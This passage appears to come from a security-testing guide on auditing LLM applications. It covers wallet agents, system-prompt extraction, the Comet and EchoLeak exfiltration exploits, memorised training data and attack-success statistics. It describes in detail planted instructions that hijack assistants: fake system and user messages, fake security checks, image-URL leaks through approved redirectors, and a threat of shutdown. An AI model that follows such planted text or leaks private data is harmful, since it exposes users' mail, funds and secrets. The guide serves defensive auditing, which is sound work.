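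The ElizaOS attacks moved ether, which is part of Ethereum itself and needs no contract. But suppose the agent had held a token that a smart contract manages, and a user called Bob had asked it to send 10 tokens to a friend. A basic transfer function takes a recipient and an amount x, and does the following for the account s that signed the transaction:

1. Stop if b(s) < x.
2. Subtract x from b(s).
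3. Add x to the recipient's balance.

An auditor would want only the owner of an account, or somebody the owner has authorised, to be able to move its tokens. The total should also stay the same in every transfer:

Σ b(i) = S

where S is the number of tokens in existence. The attack breaks neither rule. The false memory leads the model to pass the attacker's address to the wallet plugin, which signs the transaction with the wallet's real key. The network checks the signature and finds it valid. The contract then takes 10 tokens from the agent's balance and adds 10 to the attacker's, so the total is unchanged.

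The auditor could read every line, run a fuzzer for a month and prove both rules mathematically, and the contract would still carry out this transfer. It should, because from the contract's side the transfer is identical to one that Bob wanted. The property that failed was

recipient of the transaction = recipient that Bob named

The contract cannot check this because it never receives Bob's message, so the agent's code has to check it before the plugin signs. An audit report on the contract could be correct and still give Bob no protection, and he might not realise this if the agent's website displayed the report.

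### Auditing an agent that controls a wallet

An audit of an agent with a wallet has to follow the path from the text the agent reads to the transaction it signs. Zealynx's *When LLMs Sign Transactions*, a guide from a firm that sells such audits, suggests asking "what exact transaction can this system produce at its worst moment?" Auditors can answer much of this question from the code by working out which recipients, amounts and functions the signing component would accept if an attacker controlled every word of the model's output.

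*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that an injection against a blockchain agent can often pay the attacker within a single interaction. Some attacks take longer. For example, token contracts commonly let an owner approve another account to withdraw tokens later. Zealynx warns that developers may treat an approval as harmless preparation because no money moves at first. Testers should therefore count an unwanted approval as a successful attack and check whether the code limits the amount approved.

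Testers should also examine the software between the model and the wallet. It might change the recipient after the model has chosen the right one, or show the user a summary that doesn't match the transaction. Many wallets simulate a transaction before signing it, but prices and balances can change between the simulation and the signature. Testers can change a price in between and see whether the agent checks again. The software should not sign a transaction if the simulation fails or if it can't interpret the transaction.

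*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes a small test of two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku. Each attempted ten wallet tasks, six of which contained an indirect injection. Most of the injections failed because the model ignored them or declined the task. But both models proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service that claims to move assets between blockchains) that they found in the documentation. An allowlist, a fixed list of approved addresses, blocked the deposit. In a scripted version of the same attack, two language-model reviewers let the deposit through.

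The researchers ran each task only once per model and told the agents that they were working on a local test network, which may have made the agents more careful. Still, the fake bridge shows that an allowlist can block a transfer to an unlisted address, however convincing the documentation is. But Patlan, Sheng and colleagues note that such a list would be impractical for people who often pay new recipients, and that an attacker may find a way to change it.

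### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Experienced web testers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had also suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future.

Parameterised queries keep an attacker's text out of the database command. If an auditor reads the code of the shop's order lookup and confirms that it uses them, the auditor can be confident that this protection holds for every input, including untested ones.

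David C of the NCSC objected in December 2025 that the comparison leads people to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. In his example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The system can label the CV as data, but it cannot send the CV to the model separately from its own instructions.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. The shop's assistant can issue refunds and a supplier cannot, so a supplier who gets a refund through the assistant has confused the deputy. Developers can fix ordinary software so that the trick stops working, but David C doubts that they can do this for a language model. He advises companies to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use.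 If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may need to do the job without a language model.

A control can be worth having even if it isn't a complete fix, and David C's recommendations support this. He notes that marking outside text as data can make injection harder, and he recommends logging failed tool calls, as attackers usually need several attempts. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. The experiments support his point about marking, since tags stopped the simplest attack on ElizaOS and, together with a warning, most attacks from hostile web pages in the study of web agents. Tags did much less against stored context.

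Some ordinary input controls do better than that. If the shop replaces the free text in its delivery notes with a menu of five options, such as leaving the parcel with a neighbour, customers can no longer write anything there for the model to read. In the formula, this reduces the attacker's possible changes to that part of the context to five harmless ones. If the server rejects everything else, an auditor can verify this limit once in the code, as with SQL injection. The shop can also require every order number to match the sender's account before the lookup runs.

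But an email assistant has to read customers' emails, so the shop can't replace them with a menu. David C's objection holds for those emails, and the auditors can only report how often their attacks worked and which limits in the code still held when an attack succeeded.

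## How do auditors test for data extraction?

An attacker who manipulates the shop's assistant may want information instead of a refund. Data extraction means using the application to obtain data that the attacker has no right to see. It is harder to prove than an unauthorised payment because a leak copies data without removing it, and because the model can invent a convincing address or password that belongs to nobody.

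Testers look for four kinds of data, and the attacker starts from a different position for each.

| Target | Attacker's access | Test | Proof of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context (system prompt, tool descriptions) | Can send messages to the application | Ask for the instructions directly, indirectly and over several messages | A planted string or detail from the real prompt appears in a reply |
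| Other users' data in retrieval or memory | Has an ordinary account | Request each user's records from every other account | The victim's canary appears in the attacker's reply |
| Data in connected accounts | Can put text where the assistant will read it | Plant the text, then have the victim make an ordinary request | The victim's canary arrives at a server the testers control |
| Text memorised in training | Can query the model, and sometimes train it further | Ask the model to continue a known text, or rank a planted secret by its probability | A long word-for-word match, or a high rank for the secret |

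### Theft and secrecy on a blockchain

Smart contract auditors seldom need tests like these, because a contract's state on a public blockchain is readable by design. They usually worry most about the theft of assets, which is visible in the balances, as it was in the vault after the re-entry attack.

Some smart contracts depend on a temporary secret. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder can first publish a hash, a fingerprint computed from the bid, and reveal the bid after bidding closes. If bids are whole dollars up to 10,000, a rival can compute all 10,000 hashes and find the one that matches. Bidders therefore add a long random number to the bid before hashing it, and an auditor can confirm from the code that the contract expects one.

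### Canaries that survive a summary

In the test copy of the shop's assistant, the testers put a different canary string in each place they want to protect: the victim's order, the victim's memory note, the staff notes and the system prompt. If a canary appears in a reply to the attacker, the testers know that data leaked and where it came from. The model can't have guessed the string if it is long and random.

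Searching only for the planted string misses leaks in which the model rewords what it read. For example, the assistant might tell the attacker that the victim's parcel is a birthday present going to a lighthouse, which is a serious leak even though it doesn't include the random code in the order record. Testers should plant an unusual fact next to each string and search the replies for both. They should also look for translated, reversed or encoded copies, since an attacker may ask for these to get past a filter.

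If the victim's canary appears in the logged context of a conversation with the attacker, the access controls have failed, even if the reply does not contain it.

### Hidden context

An attacker needs only an email address to get the assistant's instructions. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this extraction with an agent that learns which of 28 strategies suit each target. Half of the strategies are single requests and half are longer conversations. They reported success on all 41 commercial models they tested. A single request for self-description was enough for 33 of them.

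That success rate depends on a generous definition. In most cases Zheng and colleagues had no real prompt to compare with, so they counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar answers. Only 2% of the results were word for word, and 68% contained little more than the model's identity and general guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of these never gave the right one, so consistent answers can still be false.

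The researchers also reached the 41 models through a service that passes requests to many providers. Developers who use a model this way normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to extract. The evidence is better for Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant whose prompt is public. The extracted prompt scored 0.87 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the public one.

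An auditor can avoid much of this uncertainty by asking the client for the real prompt, but still needs a sensible way to compare it with the extracted text. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that word-overlap scores can be badly misleading. In its example, the real prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse each of these steps scores 84 out of 100 on a common overlap measure, while a reworded version with the right meaning scores 27, although a person comparing them would see the difference immediately.

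Li and colleagues also found that an older attack became less effective as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when the attacker could see only the final answer. Both conditions are common in products with tools. Their own method, which first recovers the prompt's outline and then asks for one part at a time, worked better. If a few old extraction requests fail, a tester therefore still knows little about whether a long prompt can be extracted.

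They also propose measuring what a stolen prompt is worth to an attacker:

utility = success rate of a later attack with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

Suppose the testers try to get refunds without a photograph. They succeed in 4 of 40 attempts without the leaked prompt and in 12 of 40 with it. The utility is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points. That gives the shop a reason to change the rule the prompt revealed. If the utility is close to zero, the leak may only be embarrassing.

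Telling the model to keep its prompt secret doesn't help much. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four models with known prompts. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity between the extracted and real text from 0.719 to 0.676, though the similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A detailed description of the attack methods lowered the average to 0.587. The shop should therefore assume, as OWASP advises, that people can discover its prompt.

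### Other customers' data

An attacker who wants another customer's data can start with an ordinary account, so testers need to check whether each account can read any other account's data. They test each pair in both directions, because a supplier may be able to read a customer's records even if the customer can't read the supplier's. With two customers and a supplier, there are 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, and the testers repeat each one for orders, documents and memory notes.

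Auditors test the code first. They log in as the attacker, call the order lookup with the victim's order number, search the document index for the victim's canary and request the victim's memory note. They then try to get the same data through the model, for example by claiming to be the victim's spouse or to have lost access to the old email address.

Email adds another risk because a sender can specify a different address for replies. If an attacker forges the victim's address as the sender, the mail server accepts it, and the assistant sends its answer to the reply address, the attacker receives the victim's order history without manipulating the model.

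To extract data from a document store, an attacker must make the search fetch sensitive passages and then make the model repeat them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the attacker's problem as writing queries that do both without triggering the defences. Some defences summarise or filter the passages before the user sees them. This can stop exact copying, but a summary can still disclose sensitive information.

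Testers can also estimate how much of a store an attacker could extract. If they plant canaries in 50 randomly chosen staff notes out of 1,000 and their queries extract 10 of the canaries, those queries have probably reached about a fifth of the notes. The estimate applies only to those queries, and a better set might reach more. If code blocks outsiders from searching staff notes, an attacker should be able to extract none of them, and testers can confirm this without any emails.

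### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Some attackers have no account and never receive a reply. They plant text where somebody else's assistant will read it, and the assistant does the rest with its user's permissions. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", published a simple test for this danger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, asks whether one system combines three things:

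- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send information out

Auditors can check whether an application has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can influence, and can send data out. If it does all three, an attacker can plant instructions in the content that tell the model to collect the data and send it out. An auditor can apply this test to a threat model before running any attack. The test doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed, and it doesn't cover harm without a leak, such as an unwanted refund.

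The route by which stolen data leaves is easy to overlook because it may not look like communication. As with improper output handling, the data can leave in the address of an image that loads automatically, or of a link that the user clicks. Any tool that can open a web page can also send data out. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a case from the security company PromptArmor in which instructions hidden in tiny type on a web page led Google's coding tool Antigravity to collect passwords and code, then send them out by opening the attacker's website in its own browser.

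Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws that let attackers extract data, and reports that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

### The Comet audit

The Comet browser from the AI company Perplexity met all three conditions. Its assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and published its account in February 2026.

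The auditors' threat model had two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. The computer held browser profiles, browsing data and cookies, which keep the user logged in to websites. The servers held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connect the two zones, and the auditors examined whether a hostile web page could use those tools to reach the user's accounts.

They found four techniques that worked on the assistant:

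- **Summarisation instructions.** When the user asked for a summary, the assistant often followed directions on the page about how to produce one.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** It was more likely to obey a request that seemed to be part of a security check.
- **Fake system instructions.** It often acted on text formatted to look like a message from the system.
- **Fake user requests.** It often acted on text formatted to look like a message from the user.

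The auditors built five exploits from these techniques. In each, the user only asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the contents of the user's Gmail account went to the attacker's server.

| Exploit | Techniques | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security mechanism | The page required the assistant to copy text from an "abuse detection" page, which redirected to Gmail. The assistant copied the emails and submitted them. |
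| Fragments | Summarisation instructions | The page claimed to be in three parts that the assistant had to combine. The first part redirected to Gmail, and the assistant put the emails into the web address of the combined page. |
| Fragments with a warning | Summarisation and fake system instructions | The same trick, with an added message that threatened the assistant with shutdown for poor performance. |
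| Security validator | Fake security mechanism and fake system instructions | A false policy required a check of all content before any summary. The assistant sent Gmail data to the "validator", which declared it safe with 98% confidence. |
| User impersonation | Fake user request and summarisation instructions | A false message from the user sent the assistant to a second page and authorised it to share personal data there. The second page then asked for the emails. |

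Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another, so a hostile page can't open Gmail and copy its contents. The assistant could do both because it was acting as the user. The redirects also helped disguise the request. At least in the fragments exploit, the instructions named only pages on the attacker's own site, so a filter that checked those addresses would not have found Gmail among them.

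The auditors had accidentally misspelled three words in the exploit with the warning, and it worked only with those errors. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits doesn't explain why or report how many times it ran either version, so chance may have played some part. But a tester who had proofread the text first might have recorded a failed attack. The result is also a reason to save the exact text of every attack, including mistakes, for the retest.

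The auditors made five recommendations to companies that build such products:

1. Map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust, each with its own rules.
3. Build a library of injection attacks, including ones with several stages, and run it regularly.
4. Give the assistant only the permissions its job requires, and check what it can actually reach.
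5. Validate and monitor its input as with any other user input.

The fourth seems the most useful, because an auditor can verify it in code. All five exploits would have failed if the assistant couldn't open Gmail while summarising another website, whatever text the page contained. The second is harder to carry out, since language models don't reliably keep those levels apart. Perplexity's head of security said the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch, but Trail of Bits doesn't report any retest results.

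Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, separately reported indirect prompt injection in Comet (Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*). The problem extends beyond one company. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), also from Trail of Bits, points out that every tool in an agentic browser moves data between trust zones, often along paths the developers didn't intend.

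### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a similar flaw in an office assistant that companies were already using. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chat history. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. The discoverers worked at Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the attack:

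1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions seem to address the human reader and never mention an AI, so Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search adds the email to the context along with internal documents.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image, and the image's address contains the most sensitive information in the context.
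4. Copilot normally removes outside links and images from its answers, but it misses a variant of the format that puts the address on a separate line.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts only approved addresses, so the attacker uses an approved Microsoft Teams address that fetches outside pages on request.
6. The attacker's server receives the request and records the stolen data.

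To make step 2 more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on topics such as leave and staff training, so the search could match it to many different questions. They repeated the instructions in each section. They also told the "recipient" never to mention the email, citing compliance, so Copilot's answer didn't name its source.

Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though it works only if the employee asks Copilot something that brings up the email.

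Microsoft's defences worked against the obvious attacks, so a tester who tried only an ordinary link and an image from an unapproved website would have seen Copilot or the browser block both, and might have passed the product. To find the flaw, a tester has to try every way of writing an image address and look for approved services that forward requests elsewhere, and much of that is conventional web testing.

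According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and both published details on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026).

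Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. The only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations, and similar demonstrations came earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a February 2024 attack on the same product hid inbox data in a link as invisible characters. The user had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Willison's short note *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) treats EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

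A leak can also bypass the victim's computer and network. In ShadowLeak, another demonstration from 2025, a hidden instruction in an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search a connected Gmail account and send data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service's servers, so the victim's browser and company security software might have recorded nothing. Testers therefore need to monitor the address that receives the data.

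### The support assistant's ways out

The shop's assistant as a whole fails Willison's test because it holds private data, reads outsiders' text and sends replies. Checking each attacker separately shows which of these three capabilities the shop can remove.

| Attacker | Private data within reach | Untrusted text | Way out | What the shop can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer who emails the assistant | Other customers' orders, staff notes | The email | The reply | Access to anything except the sender's own records and public documents |
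| A supplier who uploads a product sheet | The order and notes of whichever customer asks about the product | The sheet | An image or link in the reply to that customer | Images, and links to other websites |

The model has to read the customer's email and the customer has to get an answer, so the shop can only limit which private data the model can access. Code can restrict the order lookup and memory to the sender's address, if the mail server verifies that address. The staff notes belong in a separate store that the assistant can't search.

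The reply goes to the customer, so the supplier can get the customer's data only if the customer's email program loads an image or the customer clicks a link. Code that removes images and outside links from every reply prevents both. The testers should also check the shop's own website for pages that redirect visitors elsewhere, because a link to such a page would pass the filter, as the Teams address did in EchoLeak.

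After these changes, neither attacker has a path that combines all three conditions, although the assistant as a whole still does. To check this, the testers plant a canary in the victim's order and upload the hostile product sheet. The victim then asks about the product. The testers open the reply in several common email programs, because only some load images automatically, and watch for the canary at a logging server. The server has to be inside the test network, or the firewall will block the request and make the assistant look safer than it is.

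### Memorised text and canary exposure

A model can also leak training text stored in its weights, which an auditor can't find by inspecting the context. If the shop fine-tunes a model on old customer emails (trains it further on them), the model may later repeat parts of those emails to strangers.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed the standard way to measure this. Before training, the tester picks a random secret in a fixed format, such as a sentence that ends in a nine-digit number, and adds it to the training data. After training, the tester ranks every possible secret by the probability that the model gives it. The exposure of the planted canary c is

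exposure(c) = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank(c)

where |R| is the number of possible canaries. Without the model, an attacker would need about |R|/2 random guesses on average. With the model, the attacker can guess in order of probability and needs exactly rank(c) guesses. Exposure expresses this saving as a power of two (apart from a constant of 1, which Carlini and colleagues drop for simplicity).

For a nine-digit number, |R| is 10⁹ and log₂ |R| is about 29.9.

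| Rank of the canary | Exposure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | The attacker's first guess is right |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | A thousand guesses are enough |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | The model has learned something, but a search is still long |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 | About what chance would give |

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted the number 281265017 in a collection of financial news and trained a small model on the collection. The planted number ranked as the most likely of a billion possible numbers, and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. An ordinary user might never have seen it, because the model's most likely first digit was 0. A determined attacker can therefore find a secret with high exposure even if asking the model a few times doesn't reveal it.

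For this test, the tester must be able to add canaries before training and read the model's probabilities afterwards. A shop that fine-tunes an open model on its own computers can do both. Many hosted services return only text, so a shop that fine-tunes through one of them may only be able to plant canaries and try to make the model repeat them. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses both methods on fine-tuned models, because comparing probabilities can detect slight memorisation when no canary appears in the output.

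Ranking a billion candidates takes a lot of computing, so testers can compare the canary with a random sample of them instead. If none of 1,000 sampled candidates is more likely than the canary, the exposure is probably around 10 or higher, but testers can't tell from the sample how much higher.

Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in Gmail and was trained on millions of users' emails. Canaries that appeared only once among a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. Even one that appeared 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, too low for Carlini and colleagues to extract it. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies the same measure to models that predict people's movements.

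### Books from production models

Only a model's developer can plant canaries in its original training data, but outside researchers can try to extract well-known texts that the data probably included. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues did this with four commercial models in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more. When a model refused at first, they varied the spelling and formatting of the request until one version worked.

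These are the best single runs for the first Harry Potter book.

| Model | Versions of the request before one worked | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No variation needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No variation needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of their safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it sometimes accepted the same request later. Most of the other experiments, on books including *The Hobbit* and *Catch-22*, recovered at most 10% of the text.

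Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they needed a strict standard of proof. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which a model is extremely unlikely to produce by chance. They did not count new scenes that GPT-4.1 wrote with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones*. They also tested a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, and extraction failed on all four models, as expected.

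These models are no longer current, and famous books are an extreme case because many copies circulate online. The results provide little evidence about whether a model would repeat a private email that appeared once in its training data.

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text even after its developer has trained it not to. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced about 7% of the test books on average, and never more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that weren't in the new training data, with single passages of more than 460 words. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

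The percentages are less dramatic than they look because they combine 100 attempts per passage and count any match of five words or more. In the tests across authors, about three quarters of the recovered words came from matches of five to nine words, and 5.6% came from passages of more than 50 words. But long passages made up 69% of *Coraline*, which can't be coincidence. Fine-tuning on artificial stories led the model to reproduce very little text, so Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restores the model's access to text it had already stored.

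If the shop fine-tunes a model to write better support emails, it can't rely on the provider's tests of the original model. The testers should plant canaries in the training emails and repeat the extraction tests on the fine-tuned model.

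## How does a tester know that an attack worked, and how many attempts are enough?

If a victim's canary appears in the attacker's inbox, that attempt has clearly succeeded. But some attacks have effects that people can disagree about, and even clear results vary from run to run. Testers therefore need a reliable way to recognise a success and enough attempts to estimate the risk.

### Checks that a program can make

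A smart contract auditor can prove that an exploit works by replaying it on a copy of the blockchain and getting the same result every time, such as a vault's balance falling from 11 ether to 0.

A success check is the rule or procedure for deciding whether a test attack worked. For the shop's assistant, code can compare the payment records before and after each run, or search the attacker's inbox for the victim's canary. OWASP AI Exchange recommends pairing each attack text with an automatic check, and says that looking for an attack's downstream effects usually works better than scanning the model's output.

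Testers should write the checks before they see any results, and then test the checks. They can issue one refund by hand to confirm that the check reports it, and process one ordinary email to confirm that the check reports nothing. Otherwise, a check that reads the wrong payment account would find no refunds, and the assistant would appear to have resisted every attack.

The definition of success also affects the result. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public contest run by the AI security company Gray Swan, in which attackers had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. If the contest had also counted attacks that the user could see, the success rates would have been the same or higher.

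### AgentDojo, a common test bed

Many published results come from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four applications: an office workspace, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals. Within each application, they paired every user task with every injection task:

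40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

AgentDojo's simulated emails, files and web pages contain slots where an outsider could realistically write something. AgentDojo puts the attack text in a slot and gives the agent the user's task. After the agent finishes, a function checks the application for the result the attacker wanted, such as a message sending Alice a phishing link.

A language model could check whether an attack worked, but it would have to read material that contains the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that an injection good enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the model doing the checking.

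AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks the agent completes, with and without attacks, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo therefore also gives agents the attacker's tasks as ordinary requests, to check whether they can do them. The shop's testers should do the same, because if the refund tool in their copy is broken, every attempt to get a refund will fail and the assistant will look secure.

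### Calibrating a judge

Suppose the shop also wants to know how often an attacker can get the assistant to make a false promise about returns. Payment records won't show this. People can read the replies, but this is slow, so testers often give each reply and the returns policy to another model and ask whether the reply contains a false promise.

That judge makes two kinds of error. Say the assistant makes a false promise in 20 of 1,000 replies. The judge catches 18 of them, a detection rate of 90%, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 replies, which is 49. It has then flagged 67 replies, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. If the testers know both error rates, they can correct for them:

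true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%.

To measure the judge's error rates, at least two people should label each reply in a set without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the testers need to define a false promise more clearly before they work on the judge. The set also needs plenty of real failures, and the testers may have to write some because a random sample would contain so few.

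The correction is unreliable when successes are rare. If the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless replies in the labelled set, its real false alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. The corrected result would then range from over 5% to an impossible negative value. It's safer to have a person read all 67 flagged replies, which takes a little over two hours at two minutes each, and a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how many successful attacks the judge missed.

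Automated attacks can also exploit the scoring. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attack published defences and rewarded it for high scores. Against one defence, the model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about whether the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

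Even checks written in code need some human review. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest on AgentDojo, whose automatic checks sometimes gave the wrong result, so human judges ruled on appeals. Appeals mostly correct successful attacks that were marked as failures. Testers should also review a sample of the recorded successes, because a contestant whose failed attack was marked as a success has no reason to appeal.

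### What does the percentage count?

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal. Some publications also use the term for the share of attack texts, or of scenarios, with at least one success, which can give a very different figure.

The plan for the shop had 12 paths, 10 attack texts per path and 20 runs per text. Suppose only two texts ever work, both on the path from a supplier's document to a refund. One works in 8 of its 20 runs and the other in 2.

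| Unit | Successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 10 | 2,400 | 0.4% |
| Attack text that worked at least once | 2 | 120 | 1.7% |
| Path on which any attack worked | 1 | 12 | 8.3% |

All three rates are correct, but an attacker who has found the best text will keep using it, and it works 40% of the time.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest, held in March and April 2025, that shows the same effect on a much larger scale. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, each with its own tools and rules. AI judges made the first decision on each attack, and experts from government institutes were available for appeals. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts and got the models to break the rules more than 62,000 times.

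About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper reports an overall success rate of 12.7% because it counts user sessions instead of attempts. Counted by forbidden behaviour, the rate is 100%, because attackers got every model to break every rule they targeted.

Attacks through outside data succeeded in 27.1% of cases, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Success rates for individual models call for more caution. Zou and colleagues warn that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late in the contest.

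The researchers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that weren't in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten attempts, most models broke them for close to 100%. Each attack had already worked on at least one model, so an attacker without such a collection would probably succeed less often on a first attempt.

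### What zero successes can prove

If an attack has probability p of succeeding and the runs are independent, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hundred failures in a row don't rule out an attack that works one time in fifty. The 20 runs per text in the shop's plan are enough to find attacks that often work, but they provide little evidence about those that rarely work.

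An attack that rarely works can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). OWASP AI Exchange also warns testers not to dismiss a result with serious consequences just because they seldom observed it.

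At the earlier prices, 3,000 runs would cost about 270 dollars, which is affordable if code checks the results. If a person read the records instead, at two minutes each, it would take 100 hours. Testers can therefore look for rare refunds, which code can detect, much more easily than for rare false promises, which a person has to find by reading.

A small number of successes can also be due to chance. In the delivery-note test, the assistant paid in 3 of 20 runs with the hostile note and in none of 20 with a harmless one. If the note made no difference and the three payments occurred at random among the 40 runs, all three would fall in the hostile group about 12% of the time. A few dozen more runs would be an easy way to settle whether the note had an effect.

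### Three thousand runs or five tricks?

The bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 independent runs, which testers rarely have. They might run 150 attack texts 20 times each. In the extreme case, each text either always works or never does, so the repeats add nothing. The testers then have only 150 independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of such texts that work is 2%. If the 150 texts are rewordings of five tricks, and all versions of a trick succeed or fail together, there are only five independent trials and the bound is 45%.

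Real results usually fall in between. In February 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 79% by the eighth. Some scenarios were probably easy to break while others resisted almost everything, so a tester can't predict the result of many attempts from the average for one.

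Automated tools make this problem worse when they keep reusing a successful trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a comparison of two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks on a small model, and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then used each collection to train a separate copy of the model to resist attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks. At its worst, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy.

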